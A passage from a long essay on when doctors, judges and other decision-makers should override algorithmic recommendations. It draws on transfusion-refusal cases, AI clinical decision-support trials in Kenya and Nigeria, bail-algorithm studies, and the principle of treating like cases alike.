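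The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a similar refusal in 2024. Rosa Edelmira Pindo Mulla, a Jehovah's Witness living in Spain, learned in 2017 that she needed surgery. She then prepared an advance directive, a lasting power of attorney and a consent document, all of which refused blood, according to EU Law Live's *ECtHR in Pindo Mulla v. Spain*. In June 2018 a duty judge authorised treatment without her knowledge, and doctors in Madrid transfused her during emergency surgery. The court's *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024) found that Spain had violated her right to respect for private life, read in the light of freedom of religion, because the authorisation process had left out essential information about her recorded wishes. The decision was unanimous, and Spain had to pay her 12,000 euros, according to the Council of Europe's *ECHR Grand Chamber ruling against Spain*.

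The Strasbourg judges objected mainly to the procedure, and did not say that doctors must follow every document a patient has signed, regardless of what has happened since. But Law and Pluralism's *Pindo Mulla v. Spain, No. 15541/20, ECtHR (Grand Chamber), 17 September 2024* summarises the ruling as treating the refusal of a blood transfusion, even a life-saving one, as part of a person's autonomy.

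The usual argument for this position is that doctors know more than patients about what a treatment will do, but have no special knowledge of how much a longer life is worth compared with a religious duty. The patient also bears the consequences. One objection is that death is irreversible, and people sometimes change their minds when a danger becomes real. That is a good reason to check a refusal carefully while there is still time, but a weaker reason to ignore one that the patient has considered, repeated and written down.

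A competent patient's refusal does not have to meet the threshold for overriding a prediction, because it stands even if the patient and doctor agree about the risk. But a refusal can only rule treatments out, so a surgeon who thinks an operation without a blood transfusion is too dangerous can decline to perform it and refer the patient to someone with more experience.

### Doubtful refusals

All this assumes that the patient is competent, which is sometimes unclear. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires that a person be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Doctors must presume that an adult can do this, and may not infer incapacity merely from a choice they consider unwise.

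In *Re C* (1994), an English court considered the case of a man with paranoid schizophrenia who refused the amputation of a gangrenous leg. His surgeon put his chance of surviving without the operation at about 15%. The man had a delusion that he had had an international career in medicine, but the judge found that he understood and believed what his doctors told him about the gangrene. The court barred them from amputating without his written consent, and he survived with the leg. The decision would have been just as right if he had died, because it rested on his ability to understand and believe what he was told.

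The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in 1989 that the standard of competence should rise with the danger of the choice, so that a patient needs a firmer grasp of the facts to refuse a life-saving treatment than to accept it. Critics reply that this lets doctors overrule any choice they dislike by calling the patient incompetent. A moderate version avoids much of that problem by treating a high predicted risk as a reason to spend longer checking whether the patient understands, but not as evidence that they don't.

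A refusal can also rest on a factual mistake. If someone refuses blood because they believe most donated blood carries HIV, the doctor should correct the mistake before treating the refusal as final. A Witness's belief that God forbids transfusion is different, because no medical evidence bears on it. In *Re T* (1992), the English Court of Appeal allowed doctors to transfuse a young woman who had refused blood after time alone with her mother, a Witness. Staff had told her that blood was seldom necessary and that there were alternatives, so she had refused on the understanding that t, in the calculation above, was small. When she became critically ill, the judges held that her refusal was not binding, because of her mother's influence and her own condition, and because it did not cover that emergency.

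Parents have less freedom to refuse treatment for a child than for themselves. British and American courts regularly authorise transfusions for the young children of Witnesses, reasoning that the child has not chosen the faith and may die before being able to. The original 4% usually still applies to these patients, because they can be given blood if they need it. Cases are harder when a teenager shares the parents' objection. In 1990 an English judge authorised transfusions for one such boy, a fifteen-year-old with leukaemia. When he turned eighteen and could legally refuse further blood, he did so and died.

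Doctors can also go wrong without overruling anyone, by assuming a preference instead of asking. A surgeon who sees "Jehovah's Witness" on a form and plans for no blood without asking the patient is applying a generalisation about Witnesses rather than tailoring the treatment, since some Witnesses accept treatments that others refuse. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn, 2012) reports that doctors believed 71% of women with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did.

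### Recommendations that depend on values

Nobody can ask every patient about every preference, but clinical guidelines give some indication of which decisions depend on preferences most. Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A panel makes a strong recommendation when it is confident that the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, or the reverse, so that nearly all informed patients would choose the same way. It makes a conditional, or weak, recommendation when the balance is close, the evidence is poor or patients' values differ.

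In 2018, for example, a panel working with the medical journal *BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine screening for prostate cancer with the PSA blood test. Any reduction in deaths was small and uncertain, while the biopsies and treatments that follow a positive test can cause infection, incontinence and impotence. Most men might reasonably decline screening, and a man especially afraid of the cancer might accept it just as reasonably. A doctor who helps him get the test is using the recommendation as the panel intended.

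Panels may also take cost and feasibility into account, so the same evidence can support a strong recommendation in one country and a conditional one in another. Even a strong recommendation does not settle what an individual patient will accept. A Jehovah's Witness who is bleeding to death may still refuse a transfusion, although the recommendation to give one is about as strong as any in medicine.

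A hospital protocol with a single cut-off produces the advice "operate" for both a patient with a 1% risk and one with a 4.9% risk, although the second has much more reason to think it over. Software that ranks treatments can hide even more, as Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, argued in *Computer knows best?* (2019). Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments for a given patient into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

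Any such ranking depends on a judgment about what counts as better. Suppose that patients on one drug live for 24 months on average but feel ill much of the time, while those on a gentler drug live for 18 months. A program that ranks by length of life puts the harsher drug first. That order is wrong for anyone who thinks a month on the harsher drug is worth less than three quarters of a month on the gentler one. McDougall worried that the program would apply one set of values to everybody, and that patients and doctors would take the result for a medical finding. This would bring back the paternalism of "doctor knows best" in a new form. She proposed that designers make such systems "value-flexible" by using the patient's own priorities as an input to the ranking.

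Ezio Di Nucci replied in the same year that McDougall had confused advice with decisions, since the patient and doctor can still decide what to do with a program's evidence-based advice. He also thought she overlooked how machine learning could make medicine more personal. McDougall answered that she saw opportunities in the technology as well as risks. In 2022 Floris Debrabander and Heidi Mertes took a middle position, arguing that the danger to a patient's autonomy came less from how Watson arrived at its results than from how it presented them.

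Di Nucci is right that a ranking doesn't decide anything by itself. But the patient with the two cancer drugs can only make an informed objection to the ranking if she knows that it reflects a trade-off between longer survival and comfort, and the label "not recommended" doesn't show this. Showing the expected survival and side effects of each drug separately would help a good deal, even if the ranking couldn't be adjusted to her values.

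*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024) raises two objections to the further step of confining the software to medical facts. First, programs such as Watson were already producing value-laden rankings, and the practice is unlikely to stop. Second, even a purely factual output has to meet standards that its users may need to understand. The paper proposes using such models only where someone can justify the output to the patient. This is less demanding than value-flexibility in one respect, since the program need not take every patient's values as an input, but someone must be able to explain the values it does use.

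### Predicting what a patient would want

A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia cannot state any preferences. If there is no advance directive, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen, but relatives are often wrong. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies that had asked patients and their surrogates separately about hypothetical medical situations. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time.

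Annette Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014 that a statistical model might do better. Their "patient preference predictor" would use surveys to estimate what people with the patient's characteristics, such as age and sex, would want in the same condition. This raises the reference class problem again, for wishes instead of risks. If one person in 200 would refuse a blood transfusion, a model that predicts "accepts" for everyone is 99.5% accurate but wrong about every person who would refuse.

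In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a personalised version. A language model would learn from the individual's writing, such as emails and social media posts, and from their earlier medical decisions, then predict what they would say. It might well pick up a religious conviction that a survey-based model would miss. Supporters add that it could spare families some of the distress of deciding alone.

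Critics object that a choice a computer infers from data is not really the patient's own, even when the inference is correct. That does not seem to justify rejecting the prediction altogether, because relatives also guess, and their guesses are not considered worthless. The practical difficulties are more serious. People write for particular audiences, and their views may change once they fall ill. Researchers can test such a model on people who can answer for themselves, but it may be less accurate for patients who no longer can. If a patient can still speak, or has left clear instructions, a prediction adds little. Pindo Mulla had written down her wishes several times, but the information did not reach the judge.

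### Treatments that are not available

Watson for Oncology, which IBM has since discontinued, also illustrates the risk of using one hospital's advice in places with different resources. The program had taken in nearly 15 million pages of medical text by the end of 2015, but *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine* points out that its recommendations came from doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who trained it on how they would treat particular kinds of patient. It could be less useful where medical practice and economic circumstances were different. Its buyers included Manipal Hospitals in India.

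A 2026 review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, covers 26 studies of Watson from China, South Korea, Thailand, India and the United States. The share of cases in which Watson's advice matched the local cancer team's decisions ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was generally lower where patients had limited access to the recommended therapies, and for older patients and those with advanced disease.

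Those patterns probably involve all three kinds of fact. Lack of access removes an option. Age can change how well a treatment works, and patients with advanced cancer may care more about comfort than about a few extra weeks. The agreement rate combines these reasons and doesn't show whether the team or the recommendation was right. If a team rejects a drug because the hospital cannot get it, that doesn't mean the recommendation was medically wrong.

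Cost is harder to classify than supply because it can be either a missing resource or a matter of personal values. If a patient cannot pay for a drug and no insurer will cover it, the drug is not an option in practice. But if the family could pay by selling its land, they have to weigh the extra months of life against that loss. A doctor who leaves the drug out without telling them makes that decision for them.

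The remedy for a lasting shortage is to adapt the system's advice for the whole clinic. Individual judgment is then needed only for new shortages and for patients who cannot afford what others can. PATH, a global health organisation, lists advice that does not fit local conditions as a significant risk of AI decision support in poorer countries. Three recent studies in Africa tested tools that their designers had adapted to the clinics' guidelines and resources.

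*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the AI Consult tool at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record during each visit and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could leave their plan unchanged. The tool's instructions included Kenyan guidelines and a rule against treating a test as missing if only a larger hospital would normally do it. In the first month, staff feedback also helped Penda stop the tool from recommending tests the clinics could not provide.

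The study covered 39,849 visits, and about half the clinicians had access to the tool. Independent physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which group each came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and OpenAI staff helped write it. The reviewers saw only what clinicians had written down, so better notes may account for some of the improvement.

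Penda encouraged use of the tool by tracking how many visits ended with a red alert still showing and telling clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. This helped clinicians notice sound advice. But under this measure, a clinician who leaves an alert unresolved for a good reason, such as the patient refusing the treatment, could look the same as one who never read it.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then studied patient outcomes in a randomised trial in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it.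 After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, but it does not rule out a smaller benefit.

Expert reviewers again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the group with the tool. In a cost analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents. The saving may itself matter to patients who pay in cash.

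*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated the same patients and, for 491 of them, rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The model's instructions listed the seven tests the clinic could do, ruled out imaging and included a warning that patients rarely returned for a second visit.

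The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the feedback. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. For laboratory tests, 40% of the model's suggestions would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 53% would have moved it further away. The model had a list of the available tests, but the list did not show which ones a particular patient needed.

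Some of the disagreement may have been about priorities. The instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. Yet much of the improvement the academic reviewers saw came from better identifying patients with high blood pressure. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the physicians on site may have thought this did little for the problem that brought the patient in, or was not what the patient cared about.

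None of the three studies compared an adapted tool with an unadapted one, so they cannot show how much the adaptation contributed. To test whether poor information about the patient was causing the model's unhelpful suggestions, the Nigerian researchers replaced the health worker's description of each patient with the physician's and ran the model again. Its suggestions about tests moved closer to the physician's choices, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have taken the plan further from them.

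## Whether human overrides make decisions more accurate

Studies have long found that formulas tend to be more accurate than clinicians. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues collected 48 comparisons in 2006. According to Recht, statistical methods did better in 52% of them and clinicians in 10%, with little difference in the rest.

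These comparisons provide little evidence about overrides, because the clinicians usually had the same data as the formula and typically had not seen its prediction. A surgeon who tailors a recommendation, by contrast, has seen it and relies on a fact that the formula did not have.

### Bail decisions in one American city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies real overrides in the bail court of a large mid-Atlantic city. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until the case is over. The law lets the judge consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

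An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct, and recommends detention for anyone with the highest score for new crime. The judge also sees information the algorithm doesn't use, such as details of the alleged offence, the defendant's address and sometimes a court officer's note about mental illness or a threat to a witness. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

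Researchers cannot judge the accuracy of these overrides just by counting misconduct, because a defendant in jail cannot miss court or commit a crime outside. Nobody learns whether it would have been safe to release him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also arises with the surgeon who cancels an operation. They also cannot assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have detained him for a good reason that the score does not reflect.

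The solution relies on the court's rota, which assigns judges almost at random among defendants who arrive at the same time, so all the judges see a similar mix of people. But the strictest judges release just over 70% of defendants and the most lenient over 95%. If a judge released everyone with a score below some cut-off, researchers could measure the misconduct rate for that whole group, including the people whom other judges detain. Where no judge is that lenient, Angelova and colleagues extrapolate. For example, if judges who release 80% of the group see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%, a straight line through those points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%.

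Repeating this for many cut-offs gives the misconduct rate that the algorithm would produce at any release rate. Angelova and colleagues then compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compare a judge who releases 90% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 90% with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order therefore has the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

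On this comparison, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

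Experienced judges can do worse than chance when deciding whom to detain. Out of 1,000 typical defendants, the judges released about 830, and 132 of those (15.9%) committed misconduct. If they had released all 1,000, an estimated 147 (14.7%) would have committed misconduct, based on extrapolation. The 170 people in jail would therefore have added only about 15 cases, a rate of 9%. On these figures, the judges detained people who were safer, on average, than the people they released.

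The 147 in that calculation has a margin of error of about 20 in either direction, and at the upper end the detained defendants would have been the riskier group. The estimate that nearly 70% of judges did worse than chance is also rough, and the true share could plausibly be as low as 40%. The comparison with the algorithm is more certain. When Angelova and colleagues extrapolated less and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

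### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and records. The researchers then trained a separate model for each group to predict its release decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The two models performed almost identically, but the stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from information that the algorithm didn't have.

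The weaker judges were less likely than the stronger ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, a charge that does predict misconduct. After the weaker judges heard the case of a defendant accused of committing a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The stronger judges showed no detectable change.

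Twenty-eight judges answered a survey about how they decide whether to set money bail. The stronger judges gave more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, drug problems and ability to pay, and less to race. The two groups did not differ in experience or political affiliation, but former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group. Luck does not explain the differences in performance, because a judge's results in the first half of the period predicted those in the second half fairly well.

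The stronger judges may have done better partly because of the conditions they set for release, and not only because they predicted misconduct better. They more often required drug treatment, supervision or no contact with the victim. If those conditions prevented misconduct, an algorithm might also have done better had its releases carried the same conditions.

The judges' opponent was also a simple points system. Against a machine-learning model that used the same inputs, about 95% of them did worse.

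### A trial in which the judge did better

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the algorithm. They analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a common risk score that uses age and criminal history. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

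Random assignment is another way to deal with the unseen outcomes, because it shows how much the recommendation changes the number of mistakes even when the total is unknown. Suppose 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two equal groups, and the judge sees the recommendation for only one group. Without it, the judge gives signature bonds to 150 people who go on to offend and 600 who do not. With it, the judge gives them to 150 who offend and 610 who do not. Nobody knows how many defendants in each group would have behaved well on a signature bond, but on average the number is the same. The recommendation must therefore have spared about ten people an unnecessary demand for cash.

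In the real trial, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in just under 76% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not detectably change the number of mistakes. Following it every time would have led to many more unnecessary demands for cash bail than the judge made, with or without seeing it.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the cases where the judge had no advice, the algorithm would have recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations at the algorithm's existing cut-off, so the algorithm may have done worse than the judge because that cut-off was too strict, even if it ranked defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed the difference in strictness by matching release rates. If strictness is the problem,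 a court can change the cut-off for everyone instead of relying on judges to correct it case by case.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on judges and risk scores. They conclude that the scores have so far had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing, partly because judges override them so often, and that there is little evidence on when overriding helps.

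### Hiring, medicine and sales forecasts

In hiring, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, whereas one would expect those workers to stay longer if the exceptions mostly reflected something useful from the interview. Length of stay is an incomplete measure of a good worker, but high turnover in these jobs was one of the employers' main problems.

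A 2021 study by Jason Abaluck and colleagues examined how doctors prescribe blood thinners for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The drugs reduce that risk but can cause serious bleeding, so a guideline recommends them only for patients at sufficient risk of stroke. The researchers estimated which patients benefit most from the drugs and compared this with what doctors prescribed. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, measurable differences in benefit did not justify most departures from the guideline, and many doctors chose no better than at random. However, the study may not have captured good reasons for withholding the drugs that doctors never recorded, such as a patient's repeated falls.

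Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with professional radiologists, varying whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also had the history.

Human judgment has done better in sales forecasting. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust a computer's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy, and downward adjustments helped more often than upward ones. A likely reason is that people make large changes when they know something specific, such as that a big customer has just cancelled an order. Small changes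 may be little more than tinkering, and upward ones may reflect optimism.

Managers also assigned cases better than an algorithm in a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly varied whether analysts received their list of cases from a manager or from an algorithm. The algorithm's lists lowered the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The managers evidently contributed something that the algorithm did not, but the experiment measured punctuality rather than accuracy, and the algorithm replaced the managers instead of advising them.

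A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy where the AI was stronger and gain accuracy where the human was, which helps to explain the mixed record. People who are good at a task are presumably also better at recognising which advice to reject.

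### Clinicians with language models

The Kenyan and Nigerian trials described earlier mainly measured whether access to a language model improved care, not whether clinicians were right when they rejected its advice. Experiments with written cases come closer to measuring the latter, because researchers can also score the model alone.

Ethan Goh and colleagues published two such experiments using OpenAI's GPT-4. In the 2024 experiment, 50 doctors worked on difficult diagnoses. Those with the model scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. The model alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In the 2025 experiment, 92 doctors made decisions about treatment and further care. Those with the model scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as the model alone.

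The doctors in the diagnosis experiment rejected or never asked for a lot of useful advice. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so doctors now give up more accuracy by ignoring them on cases like these. But a written case has the same limitation as Meehl's contests. Everything relevant is on the page, so the doctor can't question the patient or add private information.

### Testing whether people know something extra

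A person can predict less accurately than an algorithm and still have information the algorithm lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two numbers, X and U, plus random variation. The algorithm is given only X but uses it precisely. The expert sees both numbers but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm may well predict better, yet the expert's guess still contains information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

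Alur and colleagues detect such information by looking for pairs of patients with identical recorded features. Suppose the doctor admitted one patient to hospital and sent the other home, and only one of them turned out to need hospital care. If the doctor had only the recorded features to go on, they would admit the right patient only about half the time. The researchers swap the two decisions and check whether the number of mistakes goes up or down. If swapping adds mistakes far more often than it removes them, the doctor must have been using other information. Formally, the test checks whether decision and outcome are independent once the recorded features are fixed.

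They applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The score leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules based on the score.

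| Who goes into hospital | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

All of these rules made a larger share of correct decisions than the doctors did, but the doctors still passed the test for extra knowledge. In 44 of 1,000 pairs with identical entries, swapping the decisions would have changed the number of mistakes, and the doctors had chosen correctly in 42 of those. Choosing by coin toss would produce a result that good less than once in ten billion attempts.

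One weakness is that admission can affect the outcome. Patients counted as needing hospital care if, among other things, they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, and patients already on a ward may be more likely to get one. That would make the doctors' judgment look better than it was. Alur and colleagues reply that they could see whether discharged patients came back, and that a different specialist normally decided on the procedure. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

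Passing the test also does not mean that a doctor's overrides help. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that extra information has value only if it changes what someone does. The hospital's 5% limit on the risk of death, which treats a death as 19 times as bad as a success is good, illustrates this. If b is the benefit of a success and r the risk of death, the expected gain from operating is

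b × (1 − 20r)

At a risk of 4%, the gain is 0.2b. Suppose an examination will show, with equal probability, that the patient's true risk is 3.5% or 4.5%. The surgeon will have a better prediction but will operate either way, so the examination doesn't improve the decision. Now suppose it will show a risk of 2% or 6%, again with equal probability. At 6%, operating would mean an expected loss of 0.2b, which the surgeon can avoid by cancelling. This happens half the time, so the examination is worth 0.1b. In general, the value of a person's extra information is the chance that it reverses the decision multiplied by the average loss that the reversal avoids.

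Shah and colleagues tested the idea with an AI model and five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. Across the 25 pairings of radiologist and condition, the readings improved the model's predictions considerably on average. When a missed disease and a false alarm counted as equally bad, the readings that improved predictions most also tended to improve decisions most. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed disease, the readings were estimated not to improve decisions in 18 of the 25 pairings. Even among the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, about 97% of the readings did not justify changing the decision.

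The radiologists knew exactly as much in both calculations. A hospital that sends a doctor the cases where doctor and model disagree most could therefore waste much of the doctor's time. (The study treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth, so it measured agreement with colleagues, not confirmed disease.)

### How people misuse private information

Maya Balakrishnan, Kris Ferreira and Jordan Tong ran experiments in which people forecast product demand with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, and they gave their own about the same weight whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked.

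Averaging a formula's estimate with a person's can give too little weight to strong evidence and too much to a guess. In Meehl's example, the formula gives a professor a 0.84 chance of going to the cinema, but a colleague who has seen his hip cast puts it at zero. The average is 0.42, which is absurd for a man who cannot leave his bed. On another Friday the professor is healthy, and the colleague has only a vague feeling that the chance is about 0.5. Averaging then lowers the formula's sound estimate to 0.67. The colleague should have ignored the formula on the first Friday and followed it on the second.

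Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people did better when they knew which facts the algorithm had used. They did better still when told to start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for what it had missed.

People can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, and a shadow on the X-ray is nine times as common in people with it as in people without it. The shadow raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 1:1, or a 50% chance. An AI prediction that accounts for the shadow is therefore 50%. If the radiologist then treats the same shadow as fresh evidence, their estimate rises to 9:1, or 90%. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists failed to allow for this overlap and also gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions.

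People can give some facts too much weight when deciding a case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges were too lenient with high-risk people on minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people on serious ones. The algorithm's data already included the current charge, so the judges' mistake was how much weight they gave it. A model that imitated their decisions did better than the judges did, presumably because it applied their usual habits consistently.

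### Why people follow advice they should reject

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite mistake, accepting wrong advice, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. All could consult a language model's recommendations on six written cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the recommendations. Those doctors were free to reject the advice and had enough information to see that it was wrong, but they scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

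People may follow bad advice because they trust the algorithm too much, but they can also recognise that the advice is bad and follow it anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default that decision-makers are penalised for leaving. A doctor who departs from the recommended procedure may have to answer for a bad result, whereas one who followed it can point to the recommendation. Suppose the algorithm recommends a treatment that the doctor thinks has a 60% chance of doing harm. If blame for a wrong override is twice as unpleasant as blame for a wrong treatment, following the advice is safer for the doctor, though not for the patient. Albright (2025) finds signs that bail judges are also motivated by avoiding blame.

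Elections may have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual practice. Misconduct barely changed, so the extra compliance did little for public safety, though it may have protected the judges from criticism.

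How often people override an algorithm doesn't show whether they or the algorithm are more accurate. The effect of overrides on accuracy depends on whether people make them in the right cases, which an overall rate doesn't measure.

### Overrides that serve a preference

All these studies need an agreed measure of success. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use the term "omitted payoff" for cases where a decision-maker has aims that the measure leaves out. Bail is unusually suitable for this research because the law gives the judge one main aim. In sentencing, a judge may also consider just punishment and deterrence, so a sentence that looks like a bad prediction of reoffending may have been chosen for those reasons instead.

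In medicine, the omitted aims are often the patient's. Suppose a surgeon cancels 50 recommended operations, 30 because the risk seemed too high and 20 because the patient preferred to live with the condition. If 19 of those 20 patients would have survived surgery, a study that measures survival will count those 19 cancellations as mistakes. But the surgeon never predicted that those patients would die, and even a perfect estimate of their survival would not have changed what they wanted.

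The same ambiguity affects studies of guidelines. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. Adherence rates alone cannot show whether they know more about when a drug will help or feel freer to act on their dislike of its side effects.

A doctor who overrides a recommendation to respect a patient's preference can still be wrong about what the patient wants. The doctors who greatly overestimated how many women with breast cancer would make keeping the breast their top priority could have made many such mistakes. Researchers would have to ask the patients to find these mistakes, because survival figures don't show them.

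## Treating like cases alike

The like-cases principle requires that cases alike in every relevant respect be decided alike, and most philosophers regard it as a minimum condition of a fair procedure. Overrides can make decisions more accurate overall and still leave someone with a complaint under this principle. Suppose two patients would both refuse a blood transfusion and have identical entries on the form, but only one has a doctor who asks about transfusions. The other patient can object that the hospital treated like cases differently.

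### What makes two cases alike

No two patients are the same in every respect, so the principle of treating like cases alike needs a test of which differences count. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described justice as a constant precept, "treat like cases alike", combined with a criterion of likeness that varies with the purpose. The philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen, in *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, considers three criteria. Two cases might be alike because they share the facts that bear on the decision, because they share the reasons those facts give, or because the same decisions are permissible in both.

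Thomsen chooses the last of these, on which two cases are alike in the sense that matters when the right decision is the same for both. Suppose one patient should not have an operation because of a failing heart, and another should not have it because of failing lungs. The facts differ, but it would be odd to conclude that fairness requires the hospital to treat them differently.

### Whether the principle is empty

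The law professor Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating like cases alike has no content of its own. To know whether two patients are alike, a surgeon must already know which facts matter in deciding how to treat them. Once the surgeon knows that, comparing the patients adds nothing, because treating each one correctly will also treat like patients alike. Westen also thought that talk of equality caused confusion and that lawyers should give it up.

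One reply is that a principle can be useful even if it is not sufficient. If two surgeons reach opposite decisions on identical patients, and only one decision can be right, at least one of them has made a mistake. A hospital can discover this by comparing the decisions, before it knows which surgeon was wrong, and then has a reason to investigate.

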